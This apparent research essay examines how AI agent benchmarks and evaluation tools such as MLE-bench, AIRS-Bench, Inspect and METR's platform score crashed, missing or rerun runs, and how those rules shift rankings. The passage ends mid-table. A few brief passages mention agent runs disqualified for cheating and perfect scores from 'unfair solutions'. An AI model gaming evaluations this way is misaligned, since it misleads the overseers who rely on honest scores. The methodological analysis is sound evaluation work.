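In their 2024 MLE-bench results, Chan and colleagues reported how many runs produced any submission, how many produced a valid one and how many won a medal. The last column below divides medals by valid submissions. AIDE was built for Kaggle competitions, while OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose harnesses.

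| Harness and model | Made a submission | Valid submission | Medal | Medals per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 98.4% | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 70.7% | 54.9% | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| AIDE, Llama 3.1 405B | 46.3% | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 59.1% | 52.0% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| MLAB, GPT-4o | 65.6% | 44.3% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

With GPT-4o, AIDE won about twice as many medals per run as OpenHands. The two agents produced valid submissions at nearly the same rate, and AIDE won 1.9 times as many medals per valid submission, so its lead comes mostly from better submissions.

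Within AIDE, by contrast, the larger part of o1-preview's advantage over GPT-4o came from producing valid submissions more often. With o1-preview, AIDE produced 1.51 times as many valid submissions, and each was 1.29 times as likely to win a medal, so it won 1.94 times as many medals overall. Comparing the models by medals per valid submission leaves out the first of these differences.

That advantage reflects ability more than luck. Agents had a tool that checked whether a file was valid and returned an error message but no score. They could use it as often as they liked, but Chan and colleagues found that they didn't always do so. Not all runs without a submission crashed. OpenHands and MLAB often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting the model until it had used the full 24 hours or produced 500 candidate solutions. In a later presentation, Chan and colleagues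 also listed agents that got into states they couldn't recover from.

The rate of medals per valid submission also compares agents on different sets of competitions, so an agent that submits valid but weak entries to hard competitions can score lower than if it had submitted nothing to them. The rate can also be noisy when medals are few. OpenHands's 225 runs gave about 117 valid submissions and 10 medals, so two medals more or fewer would have changed its rate from 8.5% to 10.3% or 6.8%.

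### What current benchmarks put in the gap

*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on building prediction models for 15 medical tasks, with three runs per task. The benchmark gives each agent a correctly formatted file of "null predictions" that contain no information about individual patients. It rescales a submission's raw score m to (m − m₀)/(1 − m₀), where m₀ is the score of the null predictions, and raises negative results to 0. For AUROC, m₀ is 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.5.

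Zhou and colleagues give a missing or malformed submission a score of 0 in their main ranking. This floor is easy to defend because an agent could get the same score by returning the file it was given. They also report a second average that excludes invalid runs. Only AI Scientist v2 had invalid runs, 12 out of 45. Excluding them raises its score from 0.355 to 0.467 and narrows its gap to the next agent, AIDE, from 0.119 to 0.007. AI Scientist v2 comes last either way, so readers can see that the rule doesn't change the order of the agents.

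Dividing the 0.355 average by the 73.3% of runs that were valid gives 0.484, the mean of all valid runs pooled together. This is slightly higher than the published 0.467, which weights tasks equally. The difference suggests that invalid runs were somewhat more common on tasks where the agent scored badly.

*PostTrainBench* uses the untrained model's score as a floor, but states that rule only for runs disqualified for cheating. Its results suggest that other failed runs were scored in a similar way. Many runs by Qwen3 Max ended after 30 minutes to three hours without valid model weights, yet its overall score was 7.4%, against 7.5% for the untrained models. Two other agents, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, match the untrained averages to the decimal on five of the seven tests. This isn't proof, because disqualified runs or models the agents left unchanged could produce the same pattern.

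The choice of floor also matters at the top of the table. If an agent produced no usable model in a quarter of its runs, scoring those runs at 7.5% instead of zero would add about 1.9 points to its overall score, which is more than the 1.6 points separating the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, from the second.

A trained model can score lower than an untrained one. On a test of health advice, the untrained models averaged 9.5%, while those trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 5.0%. A run disqualified for cheating on that test and given the untrained model's score would therefore, on average, have beaten Sonnet's runs. Someone who wants disqualification to punish cheating would need to assign a lower score. For a crash, the untrained model's score seems reasonable, since that model is what the user would be left with.

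### When the worst run sets the floor

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 agents on 20 tasks from published machine learning papers, with at least ten 24-hour runs per task. For each task, it sets the worst score any agent achieved in any run to 0 and the best published human result to 1. A run without a valid submission also gets 0.

Before rescaling, they convert each raw score s to −log₁₀|s − s_opt|, where s_opt is the best theoretically possible score. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy then counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because both remove nine tenths of the remaining errors.

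The rule for failed runs affects a large share of the data, since the agents' valid submission rates average only 55.1%. An agent that gave gpt-oss-120b a single attempt at writing a solution scored 0.161, slightly below the 0.171 of one that did the same with o3-mini. But only 32.5% of the gpt-oss-120b runs were valid, compared with 64.0% for o3-mini. Dividing the scores by those rates gives about 0.50 per valid run for gpt-oss-120b and 0.27 for o3-mini, so excluding failures would put gpt-oss-120b well ahead.

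With a harness that lets it search through many solutions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.402, and 80.0% of its runs were valid, which is also about 0.50 per valid run. On this rough measure, searching helped only by producing valid submissions more often. The true benefit of searching is probably larger, because the single-attempt agent's valid runs are likely to be concentrated on easier tasks. A high rate of valid runs isn't enough for a high score, though. The agent with the highest rate, 91.0%, used the CWM model in the MLGym harness and scored only 0.302.

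Letting the worst run define zero also means that a third agent can change the ranking of two others. Suppose the best published accuracy on a task is 90%. Agent A has one run at 85% and one crash, while agent B has two runs at 65%.

| Worst accuracy by any agent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.374 | 0.222 |
| 10% | 0.408 | 0.430 |

Agent A leads agent B if the worst accuracy so far is 50%. If a new agent then submits a model with 10% accuracy, the score of every valid run above the minimum rises but A's crashed run still scores zero, so B takes the lead even though neither agent's runs have changed. A fixed floor, such as the accuracy of random guessing, would prevent this.

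The logarithm also causes trouble at the other end of the scale, where a perfect score leaves zero error and converts to infinity. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports results for a research agent on the same benchmark. In a task about working out what pronouns refer to, at least one run reached 100% accuracy, so the agent's average on that task is infinite and would be the same however many other runs crashed. *AIRA_2* notes that such perfect scores usually come from unfair solutions. Capping the converted score would limit their effect.

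Lupidi and colleagues also compute Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend only on which agent beat which on each task. If neither of two agents makes a valid submission, they draw. The size of the gap between a floor score and a real score therefore doesn't affect the ratings, but neither does the size of the gap between two valid scores. An agent with the Devstral model, which submitted validly in half its runs, has a marginally higher average score than GPT-4o in MLGym (0.179 against 0.178), but its Elo rating is 70 points lower.

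### Older rules from AutoML and solver contests

Researchers who compare automated machine learning (AutoML) tools, which choose and tune predictive models without human help, have long had to deal with missing results. The AutoML Benchmark replaces a failed result with the score of a constant predictor, a model that gives the same prediction for every input. TabArena, a leaderboard for methods that work on tables of data, uses a stronger substitute, the score of a random forest with default settings. A random forest averages many decision trees and usually gives respectable results without tuning.

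The score substituted for a crashed run can decide which tool ranks higher. Suppose tool A averages an AUROC of 0.90 on nine datasets and crashes on a tenth, while tool B averages 0.88 on the nine and scores 0.84 on the tenth. B's overall average is 0.876. Replacing A's missing score with a constant predictor's 0.5 gives A an average of 0.86, which is below B's, while using a random forest's score of, say, 0.80 gives A 0.89, which is above it.

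One objection to the constant predictor is that it is unrealistically bad, because anyone whose tool crashed would try something simple before giving up. A single crash scored this way can outweigh small but consistent advantages on the other datasets. The random forest is a more realistic fallback, but using it credits a tool with a model the tool didn't build, and a tool that does worse than a random forest would score higher by crashing. For research agents, the equivalent of the random forest would be a simple working solution that the evaluator prepares for each task.

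Contests between solvers, programs that search for solutions to logic and optimisation problems, measure running time, so a run that times out has no finishing time to score. Counting it as the time limit would understate the time the solver needed by an unknown amount. A common measure called PAR10 counts each timeout as ten times the limit.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 seconds. Solver A finishes nine problems in 100 seconds each and times out on the tenth, while solver B takes 800 seconds on each of the ten. PAR10 counts A's timeout as 10,000 seconds, so A averages (900 + 10,000)/10 = 1,090 seconds and loses to B, which averages 800. If the timeout counted only as the limit, A would average 190 seconds and win. B wins only when the multiplier is above 7.1, and nothing about the solvers makes ten a better choice than five. The choice depends on how much the organisers value reliability compared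 with speed. A multiplier of ten also makes the average sensitive to infrastructure failures, because a single timeout caused by a slow machine adds as much to A's total as 100 of its normal runs.

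## Rerunning failed runs

Evaluators who rerun a failed run don't have to choose a substitute score for it. Every planned run can end with a real result, and every task can keep its intended weight in the average. But the new attempt may take a different path from the one that crashed, so rerunning can distort a score in much the same way as excluding the crashed run.

### What rerunning estimates

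Let s, f and e be the chances that an attempt succeeds, fails on its merits or ends in an error, so that s + f + e = 1. If the evaluator reruns each errored attempt until one ends without an error, a planned run succeeds on its first attempt with probability s, on its second with probability e × s, on its third with e² × s, and so on. These add up to s/(1 − e), or s/(s + f), which is also the expected success rate if the evaluator excludes errored runs instead of rerunning them.

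Most evaluators stop after some number of retries, R, and then record a zero. The sum then has only R + 1 terms and comes to s(1 − e^(R+1))/(1 − e). For the earlier agent with 24 successes, 27 failures and 9 crashes in 60 runs, s is 0.40, f is 0.45 and e is 0.15:

| Retries allowed | Expected score | Planned runs left without a result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 15% |
| One | 46.0% | 2.3% |
| Two | 46.9% | 0.3% |
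| No limit | 47.1% | 0% |

One retry recovers most of the missing results. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of how agents respond to false accusations, allows at most two retries, and only for trials that left nothing to score. Longer runs may need more. At 0.02 faults per hour, 38% of 24-hour attempts crash, so 15% of planned runs would still have no result after one retry and 6% after two.

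The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently, which is wrong during an outage. The longest outage in the *Athanor* campaign lasted 69 minutes, and a harness that waits one minute between retries would use up three retries long before the outage ended. *Relic* (2026), which studies groups of collaborating agents, instead pauses all remaining launches when a provider goes down.

Rerunning crashed runs has a clear advantage over excluding them when crashes happen mostly on hard tasks. In the earlier example where five of the ten runs on the hard task crashed, pooling the completed runs gave a success rate of 60%. Rerunning the five would, on average, add one success and give the correct rate, 10/20 = 50%. The score on the hard task would also be based on ten runs instead of five.

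If infrastructure failures keep a task from ever finishing, the protocol in *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training for agents, leaves the whole evaluation incomplete, because dropping the task from the denominator could improve the reported score.

### Errors that depend on how the run was going

Rerunning fixes the mix of tasks, but it doesn't fix the bias that exclusion causes within a task. In an earlier example, an agent had a true success rate of 50%, and 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded finished without an error, compared with 60% of those that would have failed. So 45% of all attempts finish and succeed (s = 0.45) and 30% finish and fail (f = 0.30). Rerunning until there is no error therefore gives a success rate of 0.45/0.75 = 60%. The rate is too high because attempts with a bad approach crash more often, so more of them are replaced.

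Inspect's retry_on_error option repeats a sample after an error, up to a number of times the evaluator chooses. Inspect's documentation warns that this can shift the results. If an agent has a bug that only certain inputs trigger, those inputs get extra attempts and could have a higher chance of success. The documentation therefore recommends checking afterwards that retried samples don't have significantly different results from the others. Inspect stores the original errors with each sample, so the two groups are easy to separate.

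The comparison should use runs of the same task and include a fair number of retried runs. If seven of the nine reruns in the 60-run example succeeded, their success rate would be 78%, compared with 47% for the other 51 runs. But if both groups were equally likely to succeed, the reruns would still do at least that well by chance about 9% of the time.

More seriously, the check can't detect the bias in the 50% example. The final attempt of a retried run comes from the same distribution as any other attempt that finishes, so about 60% of both the retried runs and the others succeed. The two rates match, but both are ten points too high. The check can detect that some inputs behave differently, but not that bad attempts at the same input tend to crash.

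To find that tendency, the evaluator has to look at the attempts that crashed. If the agent recorded its model's validation accuracy, the evaluator can compare third-hour accuracy in the crashed attempts with third-hour accuracy in those that finished. If the crashed attempts were already behind, the crashes were probably not independent of the outcome.

*ThunderSync* requires a retry to use the same random seed. This would avoid the problem if the agent then repeated the same steps, because the rerun would show what the crashed attempt would have achieved. But models served through commercial APIs seldom produce exactly the same output twice, and small timing differences can change the steps an agent takes in a long run.

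Repeating a single failed model call is much safer than repeating a whole run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which studies the damage agents do, examined a harness that tries each call up to three times. If all three tries fail, the harness records the run as an error, so the retries can't hide an error. The retries also never combine several runs or pick the best one. However, the paper notes that the model may give a different reply on the second try, and that the harness keeps no record of retries.

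### Rerunning only the suspicious failures

Reruns can inflate a score even if nothing crashed. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 40%, and a reviewer finds half of its genuine failures suspicious and reruns each of them once. The reviewer reruns 30% of all runs, and 40% of those reruns succeed, so the score rises by 12 points to 52%. If the reviewer keeps rerunning failures by the same standard, the score reaches 57%.

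If the true success rate is p and a reviewer reruns a share q of the failures once, the expected score rises by q × p × (1 − p). At a true rate of 40%, rerunning one failure in ten adds 2.4 percentage points. Rerunning the same share of successes would bring the expected score back to 40%, but reviewers rarely find a success suspicious. *Async-RBench* states that a low score never justifies a rerun.

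A written list of the failures that justify a rerun leaves less to the reviewer's judgment. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, at a compute cost of more than $300,000. They reran trials after login errors, provider outages, bursts of rate limiting, containers that failed to start and corrupted result files. They did not rerun trials in which the agent exceeded the task time limit, refused the task or filled its context through its own actions. In unclear cases, someone inspected the transcript and recorded the decision.

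*HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of agents on personal computers, has a looser rule. Wrong answers stand, but the evaluator also reruns attempts that end in an empty answer, unreadable output or a hard timeout. An agent that answers correctly 40% of the time, wrongly 40% of the time and not at all the other 20% would score 50% if it were rerun until it answered. Under Shi and colleagues' standard, it would score 40% if the agent itself had caused the missing answers.

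*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on operating computer infrastructure, retries an attempt without scoring it if anything goes wrong before the agent starts. Once the agent has started, the attempt counts, even if it times out or exits abnormally. An agent that disables its own network connection fails the checks that depend on it and doesn't get a retry. If the damage stops the grader from running at all, the attempt gets zero. This rule requires almost no judgment, but it would work badly for day-long research runs, because most hardware faults in a 24-hour run happen after the agent has started.

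Exclusion rules can be lopsided in the same way as reruns. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) used a simulated user to answer the agents' questions, and an audit of all 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. A wrong answer disqualified a run only if it could have changed the result on a criterion that the run failed. Runs that passed because of a wrong answer stayed in, so the rule tends to raise scores.

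Software can make selective reruns easy. UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes commands for managing an evaluation while it runs. The requeue command repeats a sample that ended in an error or that a person cancelled, and it rejects samples that completed successfully. Other commands display a run's transcript and grade its unfinished work. Someone could therefore watch a run go badly, check its interim score, cancel it and requeue it. Each command has a legitimate use, but evaluators should have to justify a cancelled run in the same way as a crashed one, preferably without having seen its interim score.

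Keeping the replaced attempts lets others check these decisions. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, archives both the invalid attempt and its replacement, and a separate file records which one counts.

### METR's rules for testing capabilities

In its 2024 guidelines, METR gives evaluators three ways to handle a spurious failure, meaning one that is easy to fix. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch over the failure and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. These options can produce very different scores. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs, fails for real reasons in 30% and fails for spurious reasons in the other 30%.

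| Option | Assumption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and rerun | The fix removes every spurious failure | 57% |
| Patch and continue | Four in ten patched runs succeed | 52% |
| Count as a success | Every spurious failure would have been a success | 70% |

The four-in-ten figure comes from a trial in which METR patched ten GPT-4o runs, so the 52% is only a rough guide. Counting the runs as successes takes no extra work but gives a score the agent probably couldn't reach, because an agent that gets past one mistake can still make another.

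METR also says that evaluators should not lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. This rule suits tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer may want a low score. A score that is too low may lead the developer to release a model that is more dangerous than anyone realised, while one that is too high may lead it to add unnecessary safeguards.

The same rule would bias a ranking, because each agent's score increase depends on how readily staff find reasons to rerun its failures. Suppose agent A has a true success rate of 40% and agent B 45%. Staff know A's harness well and rerun half of its failures once, but they find only a tenth of B's failures suspicious enough to rerun. A then scores 52% and B scores 47.5%.

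Taken literally, the rule could also let luck raise a score. An evaluator who repeated all 60 runs of an agent with a true success rate of 40%, and kept whichever total was higher, would report about 43.6% on average. In a ranking, the evaluator's discretion should not raise or lower scores, so the evaluator needs to use the same rerun triggers for every agent and accept the rerun's result.

### Restarting or resuming

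Resuming an interrupted run from saved state can avoid the selection effect entirely, because the attempt continues from where it stopped even if it was going badly. In an earlier example, an agent with a true success rate of 50% took 24 hours to succeed but only two hours to fail. Restarting after every crash would give a measured success rate of 39%, the same as excluding crashed runs, because each new attempt that was heading for success could crash at any point in another 24 hours. Resuming the crashed runs would give the true rate of 50%.

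Resuming a run only works if the saved state is complete enough. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* explains that Inspect can save the agent's conversation, the files in chosen folders and the record of events, but not running processes or the contents of memory. By default, Inspect makes a checkpoint after every 500,000 tokens the agent uses, and it always waits for the agent's current turn to end.

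This is awkward for machine learning research. If an agent launches a five-hour training job and waits for it to finish, no checkpoint of the agent's run can be saved until the job ends. If the agent runs the job in the background, checkpoints can continue, but the training process won't restart after a crash. The agent would then resume with a conversation in which training is still running, and would have to notice that it isn't.

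Large files can also make a checkpoint fail. Inspect limits each transfer of container files to 4 GiB by default, and the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 13 GiB at two bytes per parameter. A checkpoint that exceeds the limit fails with a warning, and by default the run continues without it. Checkpoints also never include folders named .cache, where Hugging Face's software normally puts the models it downloads. The agent may have to download them again, which uses up time and could fail if the network is down.

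*Checkpointing & resume*, the documentation for METR's evaluation platform, warns that most agents run on the platform don't yet support checkpoints and that the lack of them causes no visible error. If neither the task nor the evaluator lists any folders to save, the platform saves the conversation but none of the container's files. An agent that had trained a model could then resume with a detailed record of the training but without the model itself. METR advises trying a short run first to confirm that checkpoints work.

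The harness also needs a rule for how much of the time budget a resumed run has already used. Suppose an agent has ten hours, the last checkpoint was at hour five, the machine failed at hour six, and the repair took three hours. The resumed run has used five hours if only the work saved at the checkpoint counts, six if the lost hour also counts, and nine if the repair counts too.

| Treatment | Time the agent has left |
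|---|---|
| Restart from the beginning | 10 hours |
| Resume with the usage saved at the checkpoint | 5 hours |
| Resume with the original clock still running | 1 hour |

Inspect uses the second treatment for both time and tokens. The agent gets back the hour of work it lost, and the repair doesn't count against its limits, which seems fairest. However, Inspect doesn't restore a limit that covers only part of a run, so an agent could receive that allowance twice.

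METR lists the settings that an evaluator can safely change before resuming a run, including the time limit, the token limit and the model's configuration. These changes are safe only in the sense that the saved run will still load. For example, raising the time limit only for resumed runs would give them more time than the other runs.

If only the grader crashed, the agent doesn't need to run again. METR's platform can keep the finished work, load corrected scoring code and grade the run again. Regrading costs far less than a rerun and doesn't give the agent a second attempt. If the correction could change other results, the evaluator should regrade every run with the corrected code.

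A restart should leave nothing from the first attempt within the agent's reach. If a trained model remains in the submission folder, the second attempt could crash in its first minute and still score well. *ThunderSync* resets the environment and the agent's history, and the consumer-agent study gives each rerun a clean account. Research agents may also leave traces outside the container, such as a model uploaded to a website or results on a shared disk, which a new container won't remove.

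### Runs that hang again

A run that hangs may never produce an error. Inspect's documentation describes a loop in which a few samples hang, someone kills the evaluation, and the retry starts the same samples, which hang again. When Inspect recovers an evaluation that died, it normally marks every unfinished sample for another attempt, but the incomplete-action setting can make it record them as final errors instead.

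A second setting, incomplete-max, limits how many samples Inspect may close in this way. Without it, an outage that interrupted most of an evaluation could turn most of the samples into permanent errors. With the limit at 0.1, recovery by hand stops if more than a tenth of the samples were unfinished, while automatic recovery goes back to retrying them. (A value of 1.0 means one sample, not 100%.)

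Closing the samples ends the loop but also affects the score, because Inspect excludes errors from the denominator by default. If the agent caused the hang, for example by starting a program that waits forever for keyboard input, closing the sample as an error removes a genuine failure. The evaluator can avoid this by cancelling the run while it is still live. According to UK AISI, Inspect's cancel command grades the work done so far by default.

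A less disruptive command cancels only the stuck tool call. The model receives the usual timeout message, and the run continues with its earlier work intact. This doesn't always work, because some stuck processes don't respond to the cancellation.

Inspect also keeps a temporary database of samples that have finished but are not yet in the main log. It deletes this database three days after the evaluation process ends, so an evaluator who discovers a crash later than that may have to repeat runs that had already finished, including successful ones.

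### Models that change between attempts

A rerun is a fair replacement only if it tests the same model. Shi and colleagues used some model names, such as those for Google's preview models, that don't refer to a fixed version, so the company can update the model behind the name. They therefore reported the exact names and the dates of the runs. The dates let a reader see that the model might have changed before a late rerun, but they don't make that rerun comparable.

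If the model has improved since the original runs, the effect on the results could be out of proportion to the number of reruns, because crashes fall mostly on long, hard tasks, where a better model has the most room to improve. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, and by rerunning failures within days. If weeks have passed, they can also repeat some finished runs to check whether the model has changed, though a few repeats will only reveal a large change. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, evaluators have to leave the failed runs as missing.

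### The cost of repeating a day-long run

If faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and every fault sends a run of t hours back to the beginning, the expected machine time is (exp(λt) − 1)/λ hours, where exp is the exponential function. At 0.02 faults per hour, and ignoring the time needed to start again:

| Length of run | Expected hours with restarts | Expected hours when resuming from hourly checkpoints |
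|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| 24 hours | 30.8 | 24.2 |
| 72 hours | 161 | 72.7 |

Checkpoints are hardly worth adding for short runs. OpenAI recommends 225 runs of 24 hours each for MLE-bench, and without checkpoints, restarts would add about 1,500 GPU-hours to the planned 5,400. A three-day run would take more than twice its planned time on average, so an evaluator who can't resume such runs may be unable to finish them.

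Finding faults before the long runs begin wastes less compute. Shi and colleagues first ran every combination of model and harness on 1% of each benchmark's tasks, then on 10%, then on the rest. The first stage was meant to catch problems that would otherwise have spoiled every run, such as a harness that couldn't be installed in a benchmark's containers.

If the budget covers only some of the reruns, tasks that lost all their runs should come first, followed by those with the fewest results. The evaluator can set this order without looking at scores. Starting with tasks where an agent did surprisingly badly would inflate scores in the same way as rerunning suspicious failures.

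## Why evaluators' numbers cannot be compared directly

Two evaluators can run the same agent on the same tasks, lose the same runs to the same outage and publish different scores if one excludes the lost runs and the other counts them as failures. Both scores may be correct, because the two rules measure different things. But evaluators seldom publish their rule for lost runs with the score, so a difference between two evaluators' scores may come from their rules as much as from their agents.

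### One outage under six sets of rules

The table below applies the rules of six evaluators and tools to the earlier example of 60 runs, with 24 successes, 27 failures and 9 lost runs. It assumes a provider outage caused all nine losses. Harbor is the harness from Terminal-Bench's developers, and its row uses the rerun rules that Shi and colleagues wrote for it. The row for HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, assumes that HAL would treat lost runs like the TAU-bench runs that never reached its grader.

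| Evaluator or tool | What happens to the lost runs | Where the rule appears | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The evaluation stops at the first error; if the evaluator allows errors, the runs drop out | Documentation | None by default, otherwise 47.1% |
| MASEval | They drop out | Documentation | 47.1% |
| METR | Staff restart them or leave them out | Guidelines and evaluation reports | About 47% |
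| Harbor | Staff rerun them | Research paper | About 47% |
| MLE-bench leaderboard | For some entries, failing scores fill the gaps | Footnote | 40.0% |
| HAL | They stay in as failures, and HAL marks the score as a lower bound | Stored results and a later correction | 40.0% |

Evaluators who handle outages the same way can still differ on other failures, such as timeouts. If the nine runs had instead reached the task time limit with nothing useful to grade, Shi and colleagues would keep those results, which gives 40.0%. MASEval advises excluding tasks that exceed their deadline, which gives 47.1%.

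A shared rule also has to be enforced. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how the benchmark's staff asked the makers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit their scores with the correct time limits. OB-1 then returned to the leaderboard and was again the highest-scoring agent, so the new runs were needed to establish that the wrong limits had not created its lead.

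The rule for handling failed runs matters more when a developer tests on only part of a benchmark. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists a 30-task version of MLE-bench and a 10-task version of PaperBench. One missing task result can change the score by up to 3.3 percentage points on the 30-task set and 10 points on the 10-task set, compared with 1.3 points on the full MLE-bench.

### What 50 code repositories do with failures

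*Rollout Cards* examined how evaluation software treats failures and whether it reports them, using fixed snapshots of 50 public code repositories taken in April 2026. Each repository calculates a benchmark score, a leaderboard rank or a training metric. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside its headline score. Eight of the repositories were tools and agents for software engineering benchmarks, 15 were frameworks for training models by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), and 13 were general evaluation tools. The other 14 included benchmarks for agents that use websites, phones or other software, and three for machine learning or scientific work.

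The researchers looked for seven patterns in the code:

- an error in the scoring function becomes a score of zero
- training software discards groups of runs that all received the same reward
- the program saves a run only if it exits cleanly
- the average covers only the runs that reached the scoring step
- one failed tool call late in a run discards all the earlier steps
- an unreadable verdict from a grading model becomes a fixed score
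- developers build training data only from runs that a faulty harness marked as correct

They then gave each repository a severity grade from 0 to 3. OpenAI's simple-evals has two entries because its code handles failures differently on one of its tests, so the 50 repositories have 51 entries.

| Grade | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A single pattern can change the headline number | 11 |
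| 2 | One or more patterns are present, and a reader can't detect them from the published results | 31 |
| 1 | The software logs failures but leaves them out of the denominator without counting them by type | 9 |
| 0 | All failures appear beside the score | 0 |

In the main text, *Rollout Cards* describes the 11 entries as absorbing failures into the score, the 31 as dropping them without a visible counter, and the 9 as logging them elsewhere. These descriptions don't fit every entry. VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, has grade 3, but its code removes a task entirely if it can't read the grading model's verdict. The coding assistant aider has grade 2, but its benchmark keeps crashed runs in the denominator, so they count as zero. The three numbers therefore reflect how severe the researchers judged the problem to be, and can't be used to work out how many tools count failures as zero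 and how many exclude them.

The audit has other limits. The researchers chose repositories by category rather than at random, so the result doesn't estimate how common the problem is across all agent research. They also don't report having a second person grade the same code independently, which would have helped with borderline cases between grades 2 and 3. Reading code shows what would happen to a failed run but not how often runs fail. A grade 3 pattern that almost never occurs could distort results less than a grade 2 pattern that affects every tenth run.

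People who use these tools can still count failures themselves. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou et al.), for example, reports its number of invalid runs. The claim that no repository shows failures beside its score therefore applies only to what the software prints, not to what every evaluator reports. The claim is easy to check because the researchers link each grade to specific lines in a fixed version of the code.

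The same fault can have different effects even on one benchmark. When a container times out during testing on SWE-bench, the official SWE-bench code counts the problem as a failure. A training library called verifiers may retry and recover the result. Two agents, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, leave the problem out of the submission, which reduces the denominator by one.

### Missing patches on SWE-bench

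SWE-bench Verified contains 500 human-checked problems, and an agent has to submit a patch (a set of code changes) for each one. *Rollout Cards* compares the public results of two agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, both using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the problems, and Agentless submitted none for 4.

Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 points if they drop out. The two gaps fit a total of 116 solved problems for SWE-agent and 194 for Agentless:

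| Treatment of missing patches | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Exclude | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 points |
| Count SWE-agent's as successes and Agentless's as failures | 166/500 = 33.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 5.6 points |

The choice of rule accounts for 2.3 points, or about 15%, of the published gap between Agentless and SWE-agent. It can't change which agent ranks higher, because Agentless would still be ahead if all of SWE-agent's missing patches had been correct, regardless of why they were missing.

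To choose between the 15.6 and 13.3 figures, a reader would need to know why problems are missing from the submission file. SWE-agent's code removes a problem from that file if the agent crashes or exceeds its cost limit. Excluding the problems on which it exceeded the limit would raise SWE-agent's score by leaving out some of its failures.

Other choices can change scores by more than failure handling does. *Rollout Cards* also regraded a fixed archive of MLE-bench submissions and found that 34.2% beat the median human competitor but only 13.3% would have won a gold medal. On τ-bench, which includes the airline tasks that HAL used, different graders produced scores up to 16.9 points apart and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It therefore makes sense to check that two scores use the same measure of success before adjusting them for missing runs.

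Cost comparisons have the same problem. When a harness repeats an attempt, SWE-agent adds up the cost of all the attempts, while mini-swe-agent records only the last. The audit puts the difference at 30–100% per task on tasks with retries, and calls the larger figure an overstatement. But the larger figure is the right one for measuring what the evaluation cost to run, since every attempt is paid for.

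Excluding failed runs can also make an agent appear to use fewer tokens than it does. In a public set of runs by teams of cooperating agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586. Most of these failures were ordinary ones rather than crashes, but an average over successful runs alone would still greatly understate the tokens used by failed runs.

### How the MLE-bench leaderboard fills gaps

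A version of the MLE-bench leaderboard with entries up to February 2026 lists 26 results, usually based on three passes through the 75 competitions. According to a footnote, five of them had incomplete passes in which missing results were counted as failures. These are Operand and Leeroo from 2025, and LoongFlow and two versions of PiEvolve from 2026. The other entries have no such note, presumably because their passes were complete or because incomplete passes were left out.

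*Rollout Cards* reports that the benchmark's own scoring script drops an incomplete pass by default. The leaderboard therefore allows two rules, which can give noticeably different results. Suppose an agent wins 45, 47 and 40 medals in three passes, and the third pass has no result for five competitions.

| Treatment of the third pass | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count the five missing runs as failures | 132/225 | 58.7% |
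| Exclude only the five missing runs | 132/220 | 60.0% |
| Drop the whole pass | 92/150 | 61.3% |

Dropping the pass discards 70 valid results because five are missing. In this example it also raises the score, because the incomplete pass happened to be the weakest.

A difference of that size would matter near the top of the leaderboard. The 24-hour version of PiEvolve, whose score includes filled gaps, ties at 61.33% with MLEvolve, whose entry has no such note. That score corresponds to 138 medals in 225 runs. If just one of PiEvolve's missing runs would have won a medal, PiEvolve would be ahead. LoongFlow, which also has filled gaps, leads them both by only three medals. The footnote doesn't state what caused the gaps, so a reader can't tell whether the zeros are deserved. (MLEvolve also ran for 12 hours instead of 24, which makes the tie harder to interpret for a different reason.)

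Counting missing results as failures can also make a score look more precise than it is. If a competition has no result in any of the three passes, it contributes three identical zeros, which add nothing to the variation between passes. The reported error then shrinks, even though the evaluator knows nothing about how the agent would have done on that competition.

### Why 16.9 became 17.12

The score for the 2024 entry of AIDE with o1-preview changed even though the agent didn't. Chan and colleagues reported a medal rate of 16.9%, based on 16 passes. A late-2025 version of the leaderboard gives the same figure, but a later one gives 17.12%. The leaderboard doesn't explain the change, though a possible explanation can be inferred from the arithmetic.

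Sixteen passes contain 1,200 runs, and no whole number of medals out of 1,200 gives 17.12%. There would have to be between 205 medals (17.08%) and 206 (17.17%). The leaderboard also scores the competitions in three groups by difficulty, which helps to identify the number of passes behind each figure:

| Competitions | Later score | Medals and runs that fit | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low difficulty (22) | 35.91% | 158/440 | 20 |
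| Medium difficulty (38) | 8.45% | 61/722 | 19 |
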